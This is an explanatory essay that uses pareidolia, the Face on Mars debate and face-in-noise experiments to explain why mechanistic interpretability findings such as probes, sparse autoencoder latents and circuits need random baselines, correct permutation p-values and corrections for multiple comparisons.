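# Pareidolia, the Face on Mars and random baselines for interpretability findings

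## What do "pareidolia", "null model" and "circuit" mean?

Pareidolia is seeing a meaningful image, such as a face or an animal, in a random or ambiguous stimulus. *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia* (Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the Greek *para* (beside, instead) and *eidōlon* (image). People see faces in clouds and figures in tree bark, and in 1976 some people saw a face in a photograph of a hill on Mars.

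An observer who reports a face in rock may be right, since people do carve faces in rock. To judge the report, we need to know how often the same way of looking would turn up a face where nobody made one. Göbel and colleagues measured this for one way of looking. They gave 81 healthy adults a tablet and five minutes per picture, and asked them to let their imagination run free and draw whatever they could see. The median was nine images per picture, with no significant difference between photographs of natural scenes and patches of white noise. The participants were following instructions, so they weren't making a mistake, but finding nine images this way is no evidence that a picture has anything in it to find.

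Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the mechanisms inside it, have the same problem. A typical finding is that one part of a network represents a concept, or that a group of parts carries out a task. Several of the field's methods also return plausible findings from networks with random weights, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects these cases. (The title refers to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon, a cautionary tale about statistics in neuroscience.) Should a finding have to beat what the same method returns from noise before anyone accepts it? That depends on exactly what researchers claim to have found, and describing those claims requires some terms.

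### A sentence passes through a language model

Given the text "The capital of France is", a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, a layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and "Paris" should get the highest score.

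The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. Training adjusts them over many examples, and afterwards they stay the same for every sentence. Activations are the numbers the network's units produce for a particular input, so they change when "France" becomes "Italy". An untrained network has the same architecture but random weights. Its answers are gibberish, but it still produces activations, and a researcher can analyse them in the same way.

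A feature is a unit, or a direction in activation space, that someone takes to stand for a concept. A direction gives each of many units a fixed weight, and the weighted sum of their activations shows how strongly the feature is active. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of "feature". Researchers turned to directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things, although *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether this makes single units uninterpretable.

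A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a language model's activations, such as whether a sentence concerns a European country. The researcher runs sentences about many countries through the model, records the activations at one layer, labels each sentence yes or no, and fits a formula that predicts the label from the activations. This does not change the language model. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences that were not used to train it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines such an experiment with a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which nobody can tell without something to compare it with.

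Probes find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here *b* is a constant, the *d*'s are fixed directions, and the *a*'s are the amounts of each direction present for this input, nearly all of them zero. Each dictionary entry is a latent, that is, a candidate feature. The method assumes, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) states, that activations are sparse combinations of unknown feature vectors. For "The capital of France is", one might hope that the few active latents include one for France and another for capital cities. To name a latent, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes an explanation. The auto-interpretability score then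 measures how well a language model can predict, from the explanation alone, where the latent is active. Rewriting activations this way also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, run on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one is an input to the other. A circuit is a subset of this graph, running from input to output, that supposedly carries out a particular task, such as recalling capitals.

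To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network, which means replacing the value that each cut connection carried. Ablation sets a component's output to zero or otherwise deletes the information in it. Activation patching replaces the output with one from another sentence. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", stores the activations, and inserts one of them into the run on "The capital of France is". If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries something that distinguishes the two sentences. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this swap cannot reveal what the sentences have in common, such as that the answer should be a city.

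Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, running alone, reproduces the behaviour of the full network. One measure from Shi and colleagues is the average gap between the two on a task score, such as how far "Paris" comes out ahead of "Rome". Even if the gap is zero, a quite different circuit might match the network just as well. Identifiability means that the available evidence singles out one explanation rather than supporting several incompatible ones.

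### How often would noise do as well?

A null model is a version of the system or the data that keeps some properties of the original and destroys the structure in question. For the probe on European countries, one null model is an untrained network of the same architecture. Another keeps the trained network and shuffles the yes and no labels. The random baseline is the result of running the same analysis on the null model. The sentences, the kind of probe and the amount of searching for the best layer all have to stay the same. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such controls as a way to test whether an acceptance criterion can separate meaningful candidates from empty or misleading ones.

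The comparison needs a single number, the test statistic. It could be a probe's accuracy, a circuit's faithfulness or a latent's auto-interpretability score. The researcher computes it once for the real network and once for each of B random draws from the null model. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the observed one if the null model were true. (It is not the probability that the finding is false, though people often read it that way.) With a finite number of draws the calculation is

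p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where b is the number of null results at least as large as the observed one. Suppose the probe scores 87.8% on the trained network. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on 99 untrained networks, and three of these probes score 87.8% or more. Then p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04, which is below the customary threshold of 0.05, and the researcher rejects the null model. Where a smaller number means a better fit, as with the faithfulness gap above, one counts the null results that are at least as small.

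Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula has the extra ones. If the null model is true, the real network is one more draw from it, and its result is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The chance of fourth place or better out of 100 is therefore 4 in 100. The simpler formula, b/B, gives too many false alarms. With B = 20 and a 5% threshold, it rejects the null model whenever at most one null result matches or beats the observed result. When the null model is true, that happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The simpler formula also allows a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

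With the ones added, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). For B = 20 that is about 0.048, so the result clears the usual 0.05 threshold only if none of the twenty null networks does as well as the real one. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes that choosing 19, 99 or 999 draws makes the false alarm rate exactly 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this test for interpretability findings generally, with whatever statistic suits the method.

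A difference can be trivial even when its p-value is small. If all 99 untrained networks had scored between 87.0% and 87.6%, the trained network's 87.8% would give p = 0.01, but training would have improved the score by less than one percentage point. Researchers call the size of the difference the effect size, and report it in the original units or divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary. The effect size depends heavily on the baseline. If half the sentences concern European countries, guessing scores 50%, so the probe's advantage over guessing is 37.8 points. Its advantage over the untrained networks would be only a fraction of a point, and although both figures are correct, only this one is relevant to what the network learned.

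Running many tests also produces false positives by chance, which is called the multiple comparisons problem. Suppose a researcher checks 50 directions in each of 12 layers for a correlation with the label. At a threshold of 0.05, about 30 of those 600 tests will pass on pure noise. With a dictionary of 16 million latents, the figure is 800,000. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues apply when they test a circuit edge by edge, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 600 tests the threshold drops to about 0.00008, and a Monte Carlo p-value (one computed from random draws, as above) needs at least 11,999 draws to get that low.

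Using the wrong formula makes this much worse. Phipson and Smyth give an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random shufflings of the data. Even if no gene has any effect, b/B is exactly zero for about 30 of them, and no correction can remove these because zero is below every threshold.

Treating the whole search as one test often takes less computation. The researcher compares the strongest correlation anywhere in the real network with the strongest correlation anywhere in each null network. This also helps with informal searches, provided that someone keeps count of the items examined. A person who looks through hundreds of latents or photographs and shows only the most striking one has made hundreds of comparisons, even if they never calculate a p-value.

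### Present, learned and used

Suppose the probe for European countries does well on "The capital of France is". One might conclude that the information is present in the activations, that training put it there, or that the network uses it to produce "Paris". People often treat these claims as the same, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Presence is the easiest to establish. The word "France" is in the sentence, and any network that doesn't scramble its input beyond recovery will keep some trace of it. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered significant information from randomised versions of a model. Even presence can be doubtful, since a probe may be detecting only a correlate of the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

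To show that training put the information in a network, a researcher has to compare the trained network with one that lacks that training. The choice of which training to leave out matters. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, because it never varied. Yet a probe on the simplest of these models could tell past from present with 82.2% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A probe on a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data had almost the same accuracy, 82.4%.

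Much of the information came from the models' word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the simplest model on the full data, the probe scored 83.7% with these pretrained embeddings and 60.1% with embeddings that started out random. So most of what the probe found was learned during the earlier training rather than from the experimenters' task.

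Saying that a network uses a piece of information is a causal claim, and testing it means changing something inside the network. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied a small transformer that processes strings of brackets. A probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but ablating the depth information caused no loss of accuracy on the harder versions of the test. This is good evidence that the transformer's answers on those versions did not depend on that information, though other interventions in the study suggest that attention does use some of the geometry that probes can read.

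*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split for sparse autoencoder features. It ranks the features by how much a probe relies on them, and again by how much they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features the probe relies on seem to be mere readouts, but some influence both the probe and the model.

Earlier results are also mixed on whether a model uses the properties that a probe can read from it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. Removing a property that a probe could read very accurately did not always make the predictions much worse. But Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its performance on sentences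 that test subject-verb agreement, so that probe had evidently found something the model uses.

Claims that a network uses certain information also need a random baseline, and an untrained network cannot supply it. Deleting almost anything from a network's activations may do some damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore describes amnesic probing as including a further check that performance drops more than it does after removing the same amount of random information from the same model.

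## What was the Face on Mars, and what settled the question?

The Face on Mars is a hill about 1.5 kilometres wide in Cydonia, a region where the planet's cratered southern highlands give way to smooth northern plains. NASA published a photograph of it in 1976, and for decades some people argued that somebody had built it. Their case rested on its likeness to a face and on two statistical tests, one of the hill and one of some small mounds nearby. Each test compared Cydonia with a null model and rejected the null model. Better photographs then showed an ordinary hill.

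### The Viking photographs

On 25 July 1976, the Viking 1 spacecraft was orbiting Mars and photographing possible landing sites for Viking 2 when it took frame 35A72 from 1,873 kilometres away. NASA's *Caption of JPL Viking Press Release P-17384* (1976), dated 31 July, gives the explanation scientists still hold, that the formation "resembles a human head" because shadows give the illusion of eyes, nose and mouth. According to *The "Face on Mars"* (1995) by Malin Space Science Systems, the company that later ran the camera on Mars Global Surveyor, the Viking team released the image partly for publicity, wanting to give the public one familiar-looking landform among the craters.

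Each pixel of the frame covered 47 metres of ground, so the whole hill was about 32 pixels wide. The sun was only about 20 degrees above the horizon, so a cliff as tall as the hill, roughly 240 metres, would cast a shadow about 670 metres long, nearly half the hill's width. The radio link to Earth had no error-correcting code, so some pixels arrived with the wrong brightness and appeared as specks. These specks make up part of one "eye" and the "nostrils", according to NASA's *Geologic 'Face on Mars' Formation* (1976).

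A likeness of this quality is less surprising when there are many hills. *Highest-Resolution View of "Face on Mars"*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, describes the hill as one of thousands of buttes, mesas, ridges and knobs in the same zone. If one hill in a thousand resembled a face under a low sun, a region with three thousand hills would contain about three such likenesses. Mars has other chance likenesses too. *The return of the Martian canal-builders*, in Optics & Photonics News, mentions a crater with "eyes" and a "smiling mouth", and a lava flow that looks like Kermit the Frog.

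Two computer specialists, Vincent DiPietro and Gregory Molenaar, took the hill more seriously. They enhanced the Viking pictures and found a second good frame, 70A13, taken with the sun higher and at a resolution of 43 metres per pixel. The likeness appeared in this frame too, so transmission errors in the first could not fully explain it. Scientists gave their work little attention, according to daviddarling.info's *"Face" on Mars*, but it interested the writer Richard Hoagland. Viking photographed the hill at least eighteen times, but only these two frames have pixels smaller than 160 metres, so almost every claim about the hill's details over the next two decades relied on them.

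In *Digital imagery analysis of unusual Martian surface features* (1988), the image-processing researcher Mark Carlotto tried to recover the hill's shape from the images using a method called shape from shading. A slope that faces the sun looks brighter than one that faces away, so a computer can work out slopes from brightness and add them up to get heights. Carlotto then drew the reconstructed hill under other lighting and from other directions, and concluded that the facial impression persisted over a wide range of conditions. If he was right, the hill itself was shaped like a face, and the resemblance was not just an effect of the shadows.

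Brightness at one point is a single number, but a slope has both a steepness and a direction, so many surfaces can produce the same photograph. The computer has to choose among them by making assumptions, for example that the ground is smooth and reflects light evenly. Malin Space Science Systems, whose scientists built a similar model of the hill, warns that the results are often not unique. Carlotto's synthetic views combined the Viking pixels with his assumptions and added no new observations. If shadows had caused an error in the reconstruction, every view of it would contain the same error.

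Enhancement could also add features. Science Frontiers' *A New Face on Mars?* (1988) quotes Carlotto as seeing a possible second eye socket on the dark side and "fine structure in the mouth" that suggested teeth. Malin Space Science Systems' *Processing the Viking Orbiter Images* (1995) reproduces the appearance of teeth step by step. Replacing the bad pixels above and below the "mouth" with averages of their neighbours made the edge of the dark band sharper and more jagged. A sharpening filter then exaggerated the differences between adjacent pixels, making a few much brighter than their surroundings. These still looked like isolated squares, and similar squares appeared all over the picture. Enlarging the picture with interpolation, which blends each pixel into the next, turned the row of squares into what looked like a row of teeth.

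### A fractal model of natural terrain

Carlotto's next argument did not depend on anyone seeing a face. He and Michael Stein applied a method for finding military vehicles in aerial photographs, and published the result in 1990 as *A method for searching for artificial objects on planetary surfaces*. The method uses a fractal model of natural ground as its null model. A fractal has similar roughness at every scale, so that a close-up of a rocky hillside looks much like the whole hillside. In Carlotto (2007), in *Detecting Patterns of a Technological Intelligence in Remotely Sensed Imagery*, the model is a power law:

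Y = Y₀Xᵇ

where X is the scale of measurement, Y is what one measures at that scale, and Y₀ and b are constants. Taking logarithms gives log Y = log Y₀ + b log X, which is a straight line.

In Stein's version, Y is a surface area. The program treats the picture as a landscape in which bright pixels are high and dark pixels are low, and measures its surface area within a small window. It then repeats the measurement at coarser and coarser scales, ignoring larger bumps each time. (*Detecting Man-Made Changes In Imagery* (Carlotto, 1989) describes the operations as successive erosions and dilations, which shave the peaks and fill the hollows.) For natural ground, the area might fall from 100 to 80, 64 and 51 as the scale doubles each time. It loses a fifth at every step, so the logarithms lie on a straight line. For a truck with a smooth roof and sharp edges, the areas might be 100, 98, 95 and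 50. The program fits a straight line to the logarithms and records the error. It repeats this for windows across the whole picture, and a window with a large error may contain something artificial.

This rests on the sound observation that natural features tend to fit such a model and man-made ones usually do not. Cooper (1994), in *Fractal error for detecting man-made features in aerial images*, proposed a similar measure on the same grounds. In Cydonia, the Face scored high. Posthuman Blues (2009), a blog sympathetic to the idea of ruins on Mars, makes the argument most persuasively: the program was not designed to look for faces, yet it picked out the hill that people had already noticed, along with another disputed feature.

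But the eye and the program may have been responding to the same features. People notice a hill that stands alone with a crisp outline and strong shadows, and those features can also make a fractal model fit badly. If so, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Every picture, even one with nothing artificial in it, also has a window that fits worst. A bad fit shows only that the window differs from the model. Carlotto accepted this in 2007, when he wrote that deviations from the background are "necessary, but not sufficient" for detecting a signal, because something can differ from the modelled background without being the object sought.

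Carlotto scored 20 images, 11 of artificial features on Earth and 9 of natural or computer-generated terrain, for their fit to a fractal model, with 1 as a perfect fit. The San Andreas fault had the worst fit, at 0.945, and an eroded adobe pyramid at Chotuna in Peru had the best, at 0.997. Across the 20 images, artificial features fitted the model slightly better than natural ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. Carlotto called this a surprise and suggested that it came from measuring whole images, since Stein had used small windows and a range of scales at which vehicles differ from trees and bushes. That may well be the reason, but it means that whether artificial features fit better or worse than natural ones depends on how the researcher sets up the comparison, and there are no known Martian buildings to show which set-up is right for Mars.

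Lighting also affects these measurements, and the Viking frames were pictures of lit ground. Carlotto analyzed the same computer-generated fractal surface twice, once as a height map and once as a simulated image of the surface under light. The lit version had a much higher fractal dimension (a measure of roughness), 2.88 against 2.30, and a slightly worse fit.

By 2007 Carlotto had replaced the single-model test with a classifier that compares two possibilities. It combines roughness and fractal fit with two measures of straight lines and right angles, and calculates

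η = ln [p(z | artificial) / p(z | natural)]

where z stands for the four measurements. A positive η means that they are more typical of the artificial images than of the natural ones. This is a better question to ask, because it requires some idea of what artificial things look like. The classifier got 17 of the 20 Earth images right, though these were the same images he had used to set it up. One of its errors was the computer-generated fractal surface, which scored +1.27 and so counted as more artificial than a military tank, at +0.80. A Mars Global Surveyor image of the Face scored −0.20, slightly on the natural side. Five of the 12 images from other worlds did come out as artificial, among them a patch of Martian ground marked with the tracks of dust devils. Carlotto concluded that certain areas of Mars and the Moon appear artificial, while conceding that he had too little data for anything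 definite.

Nobody has since found a signature that all artificial ground shares. In September 2026, *Surface Technosignatures*, by Salvan and Strom, presented a new project to search for one. Strom's *Fractal index and planetary computation* reports preliminary results, including a measure of how varied the directions in an image are. The measure was high for cities and low for farmland, so a single threshold could not separate both from nature.

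### The city and its angles

Hoagland also described a "remarkably rectilinear arrangement of massive structures" to the southwest of the face, with smaller pyramids among them. He named it the City and built a book around it, *The Monuments of Mars* (1987). The Geophysical Institute's *Bogus Martian Mt. Rushmore* reports that the astronomer Carl Sagan considered an ancient civilisation the least likely explanation. Hoagland and others responded by measuring angles between landmarks, and they found numbers that seemed too special to be accidental. One favourite was 19.5 degrees, the latitude where three corners of a tetrahedron touch a surrounding sphere if the fourth corner is at a pole.

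To see how impressive this is, take ten landmarks. Any three of them form a triangle, so there are 120 triangles and 360 angles. Let a match be any angle within half a degree of the target, and assume for simplicity that all angles from 0 to 180 degrees are equally likely. Each angle then has a 1 in 180 chance of matching, and the expected number of matches is

360 × 1/180 = 2

for a single target. The true figure for 19.5 degrees is higher, because the angles of a triangle average 60 degrees and small ones are therefore more common than the simple assumption allows. If the landmarks are scattered at random in a bell-shaped cluster, one should expect about four.

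Everyone in this debate had more than one target. With ten special numbers, the simple calculation gives 20 matches. A researcher who also accepts angles whose sine, tangent or value in radians is special may have 40 targets. If their windows don't overlap, they cover 40 of the 180 degrees, so about 80 of the 360 angles will match something. Measuring angles between lines that do not meet at a landmark adds another 630 angles. A list of matches is therefore worthless unless its author also counts the angles and targets he tried. Ralph Greenberg, a mathematician, and Stuart Robbins, who runs a podcast about pseudoscience, criticised Hoagland's mathematics, as Robbins recalls in Exposing PseudoAstronomy's *Richard Hoagland* (2016). Atkinson (2014), in *Detailed deconstruction of the "face" and pyramids on Mars claims*, reports that Robbins went through the Cydonia calculations in a video and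 found that they were unsound.

Crater and McDaniel (1999) made the one serious attempt to count geometric patterns near the Face. *Mound Configurations on the Martian Cydonia Plain* studied 12 small mounds, which form 220 triangles. They looked for right triangles of a certain shape and the isosceles triangles made by joining two of them back to back. A single number, t, defines both shapes, and they tried values from 0 to 90 degrees in half-degree steps. They could shift each corner within its mound to improve the fit, but had to use the same point for every triangle that shared the mound. At t = 19.5 degrees they found 19 triangles that matched the ideal shapes to within 0.2 degrees.

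Crater and McDaniel's null model was a computer simulation that scattered 12 mounds at random among ten larger hills, over an area of about 148 square kilometres. The random mounds averaged about six such triangles, with a standard deviation of two. They ran ten million simulations and also required the corners to lie as close to the centres of the mounds as in the real data. Only about 15.5 simulations per million did as well as Cydonia. They concluded that the "random geology hypothesis" fails by a very large margin.

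This is much better than a list of matches, and the result survives the obvious correction. Crater and McDaniel tried 181 values of t on the real mounds but calculated their p-value from simulations at the best value alone. Multiplying by 181 raises the p-value from 0.0000155 to about 0.003, still below their threshold of 0.01. However, t was only one of their choices. They first noticed six mounds because these seemed to form a regular pattern, and then defined the class of mounds, the region and the kind of triangle. Six of the 19 triangles lie entirely within the original group. They also ran the analysis with a tolerance of 5 degrees, and the mounds then looked random. If the other choices amounted to only four equally good alternatives, the corrected p-value would rise above 0.01, and with 18 it would rise above 0.05.

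Treating the whole search as one test would cover all of these choices. Crater and McDaniel described such a test, which would look for any striking pattern in each random arrangement, but left it for a later paper. They expected it to make no difference, since a free search of the real mounds would also find more patterns. They may be right, but someone would have to run the test to find out.

Even a correct p-value would not have established their conclusion. The simulation places mounds independently, except that they cannot overlap, but geological forces need not work that way. Faults run in lines, and erosion along parallel cracks can leave parallel rows of hills. Rejecting independent placement is evidence that some process arranged the mounds, but that process could be geological.

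### Sharper photographs

The Daily Pennsylvanian's *A face on Mars prompts controversy* (1997) reports that Carlotto told an audience in Philadelphia in November 1997 that the odds of the Cydonia structures being natural were slim. Mars Global Surveyor had reached the planet two months earlier with a far better camera. The table lists the main photographs and how many pixels each has across a hill 1.5 kilometres wide.

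| Date | Spacecraft | Metres per pixel | Pixels across the hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | Viking 1, frame 35A72 | 47 | 32 |
| 1976 | Viking 1, frame 70A13 | 43 | 35 |
| April 1998 | Mars Global Surveyor | 4.3 | 350 |
| April 2001 | Mars Global Surveyor | 1.56 | 960 |
| July 2006 | Mars Express | 13.7 | 110 |

The camera photographed the hill on 5 April 1998 from 444 kilometres away, with the sun 25 degrees above the horizon. The picture showed a natural landform with no carved features. Anyone could examine the data, which mattered because some people suspected NASA of hiding evidence. Malin Space Science Systems' *Mars Orbiter Camera Views the "Face on Mars"* (1998) reports that the company sent the raw image to JPL for release on the internet as soon as it had retrieved it, and lists the steps the company later took to process the image. The company also reduced the new picture's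 resolution and swapped light for dark to imitate the Viking lighting, so that people could compare the two pictures.

Believers in the Face reasonably objected that haze might have hidden the markings, since it was winter in Cydonia and the camera had looked through thin cloud at an angle of about 45 degrees. Malin Space Science Systems had itself reported signs of haze or fog. According to NASA, the spacecraft normally looked straight down and seldom passed over the hill, so the team had to wait for another chance. On 8 April 2001, a cloudless summer day, controllers rolled the spacecraft 25 degrees to the side and photographed the hill again. The new image still showed no face, at a resolution that JPL said would make an object the size of a passenger jet recognisable.

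The spacecraft also carried a laser that measured the height of the ground to within 20 to 30 centimetres. It did not infer height from sunlight, so it avoided the problem with Carlotto's reconstruction. Its measurements were 150 metres apart horizontally, too far apart to show fine carving but close enough to reveal eye sockets and a nose on that scale, and they showed neither. Jim Garvin, chief scientist of NASA's Mars programme, and his colleagues took hundreds of height measurements of the hills around Cydonia and found that the Face resembled the others in height, volume and proportions. Their baseline was the real neighbouring hills rather than a mathematical model of terrain.

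The European spacecraft Mars Express photographed Cydonia on 22 July 2006 with a stereo camera that recorded relief, after distance, dust and haze had spoiled two years of attempts. The pictures were less sharp than those of 2001 but covered a wide area. ESA's *Cydonia* (2006) describes landslides on the hill, whose western wall slid down in one piece and left a long scarp. The images also show a natural formation that looks like a skull.

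The new photographs could settle the question because the two explanations implied different results from a better camera. A tenfold increase in sharpness should have revealed more of the eyes and mouth if someone had carved the hill, whereas a face made by shadows and bad pixels should have disappeared. Carlotto had claimed that the likeness persisted under other lighting, which new pictures could contradict, and the ones taken counted against it. They also came after the claim, so nobody could have picked this hill from thousands because of how it looked in 2001. The statistical tests had neither advantage. They reused the photographs that had suggested the idea, and they compared the real planet with a simplified model of nature without first establishing how often natural ground would fail the same test.

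The claim about the mounds has outlasted the claim about the Face. *The Mounds of Cydonia* (Crater, McDaniel and Sirisena, 2016) defended it again with newer high-resolution images. Sharper images can locate the mounds more precisely and show what they are made of, but they cannot turn the pattern that Crater noticed in the 1990s into a prediction. To do that, someone would have to fix the triangles, the tolerance and the definition of a mound in advance, and then count the matching triangles in another part of Mars.

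## Why do people see patterns in noise, and does it happen in interpretability?

The people who saw a face in Cydonia were looking at a real hill and its shadows. Psychologists have produced the same effect with pictures that contain only random blobs or static, so every report of a face is a false alarm. Their experiments show how often people make this mistake under given conditions and what makes it more common.

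### Faces in pure noise

Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, tested 699 students with pictures made of dark blobs in random positions. The students first practised on 40 pictures, half of which contained an obvious face, and then on 40 with fainter faces. The next 40 pictures and the 480 in the main test contained no faces, but the students did not know this. Each picture stayed on the screen for at most 600 milliseconds. A second group looked for letters in the same 480 pictures, and a third looked for faces after the researchers had added an oval outline to every picture. The first group reported a face on 32% of trials, the second reported a letter on 36%, and the third reported a face on 36%. Afterwards the vast majority of students said they were convinced that some of the pictures had contained a face or letter.

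In a 2014 study called *Seeing Jesus in toast*, Jiangang Liu and colleagues used the same method while scanning volunteers' brains. The volunteers saw faces in 34.23% of the noise pictures and letters in 38.27%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*. They searched for letters a week after the faces, in the same pictures (Hughes, 2014, *Why Do We See the Man in the Moon?*), so what they saw depended on what the researchers had told them to expect. The right fusiform face area, a brain area that responds strongly to real faces, was more active when they reported a face, but not when they reported a letter.

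These rates don't measure how often people see faces in noise without prompting. Rieth and colleagues told their students to answer "face" about half the time, and added that people who feel they are guessing can be quite accurate. *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, which used a similar task, explains that its training period was mainly meant to make people more likely to report faces. A student who was told to answer "face" about half the time and did so on 32% of trials was arguably being cautious. But the experiments do show that people who expect a face can sincerely believe they see one in noise.

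Perhaps the students were just pressing buttons at random. A technique called reverse correlation can rule this out. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, applied it to observers who firmly believed they had seen the letter S in white noise, where the brightness of each pixel is independent of all the others. The experimenter averages the pictures that drew a "yes", averages those that drew a "no", and subtracts one average from the other. If the answers are random, the result is a nearly uniform grey. Suppose instead that the observer compares each picture with a mental template, and says "yes" when

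w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + … > c

where each *n* is the brightness of a pixel, each *w* is the weight the template gives to that pixel, and *c* is a threshold. Pixels with a large positive weight will tend to be brighter in the "yes" pictures, those with a negative weight will tend to be darker, and those with no weight will average out. With enough trials, the difference between the two averages is proportional to the weights, so it is a picture of the template. Gosselin and Schyns recovered their observers' templates for the S in this way, and for a smile in a second experiment. (The smile had some help. *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* notes that those pictures showed a face without a mouth, covered in noise.)

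The effect on any single pixel is tiny, and Rieth and colleagues considered 480 answers from one person too few for a reliable result, so they pooled their observers' answers. For faces in plain noise, they got dark patches scattered around the picture. With the oval outline, which showed observers where a face would have to be, the patches formed eyes, a nose and a mouth. Liu's subtraction also produced a crude face, according to Hughes. So people were picking out the pictures that happened to look slightly more like a face.

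Averaging normally removes noise, but here it produced a face from pictures that did not contain one, because the observers had chosen which pictures went into which average. The same thing can happen when a researcher searches a large pool for examples that fit an idea and then points out how well they agree.

### When false alarms are cheap

A tendency to see faces that aren't there can still be a good policy. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Each scene gives the observer some amount of evidence *x* for a face. Scenes with faces usually give more evidence than scenes without, but the two overlap, so any threshold will miss some faces and raise some false alarms. Let a false alarm cost F and a miss cost M. Answering "face" has an expected cost of F × P(no face | x), and answering "no face" has an expected cost of M × P(face | x).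 By Bayes' rule, "face" is the cheaper answer when

p(x | face) / p(x | no face) > [P(no face) / P(face)] × [F / M]

The left side is the strength of the evidence, and the right side is how strong it needs to be. Weaker evidence is enough when faces are common or when missing one would do a lot of harm.

For example, suppose that 100 scenes out of 1,000 contain a face. The evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 when there is a face and on 0 when there isn't. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold for reporting a face is about 2.1, which gives 16 false alarms and 54 misses. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold drops to 0.14, which gives about 400 false alarms and only 3 misses. Four out of five reports are then wrong, but if each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 50, the total harm is about 560, compared with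 2,700 at the stricter threshold.

*Face pareidolia and its neural mechanism* (2018) applies this reasoning to evolution: spotting another person quickly helps much more than mistaking an object for a face hurts. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, suggest that animals matter too, since our ancestors had to notice predators. They collected 5,000 photographs of objects that look like faces, and found that software for detecting human faces missed most of them. Further training on animal faces raised the software's average precision, a score that rewards correct detections and penalises false ones, from 3.6% to 15.4%. Training on the illusory faces themselves gave 27.1%. With a different network design, the animal faces helped less, raising the score from 9.8% to 16.7%. These results fit the evolutionary explanation, but they are evidence about software, and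 the explanation is hard to test directly. Psychologists also disagree about whether people actively interpret ambiguous input as a face or have a reflexive face detector that is too sensitive (*A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision*).

The formula also accounts for the noise experiments. Most static contains no faces, so P(no face) / P(face) is normally very large. When an experimenter says that half the pictures contain a face, the ratio drops to 1, and an observer who believes this should accept much weaker evidence of a face.

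Researchers who study neural networks face the same trade-off. A low threshold makes sense when someone is looking for ideas about what a latent represents, because a wrong guess may waste only an afternoon if a proper test follows. If a company relies on the guess to decide that a model is safe, that threshold is too low, because being wrong can have serious consequences.

### How much detail a false face needs

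Hamilton and colleagues also asked in which kind of noise people see the most faces. They showed 14 people noise pictures at nine levels of detail, from broad smudges to fine static, and asked them to count the faces in each. The counts peaked in the middle, at a filter width of 16 on a scale that doubles at each level. Every participant's counts peaked at or near this width. Participants still spent time on the finest noise, so they had not just given up on it. Face-detecting software showed a similar peak.

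Their simplest explanation treats a face as four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three kinds. If features of each kind are scattered at random, with an average of λ per region, the probability of one correct feature in a region is λe^(−λ) and the probability of no wrong ones is e^(−3λ). Multiplying these and combining the four regions gives

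P = (λe^(−4λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

This probability is highest, at about 7 in 100,000, when λ = 1/4 and each region contains one feature of any kind on average. It falls to about 3 in a million at λ = 0.05, where the picture is too empty, and to about 1 in 9 million at λ = 1, where it is too crowded. Real observers are far more lenient than this calculation assumes, so how the probability rises and falls with λ matters more than its exact values.

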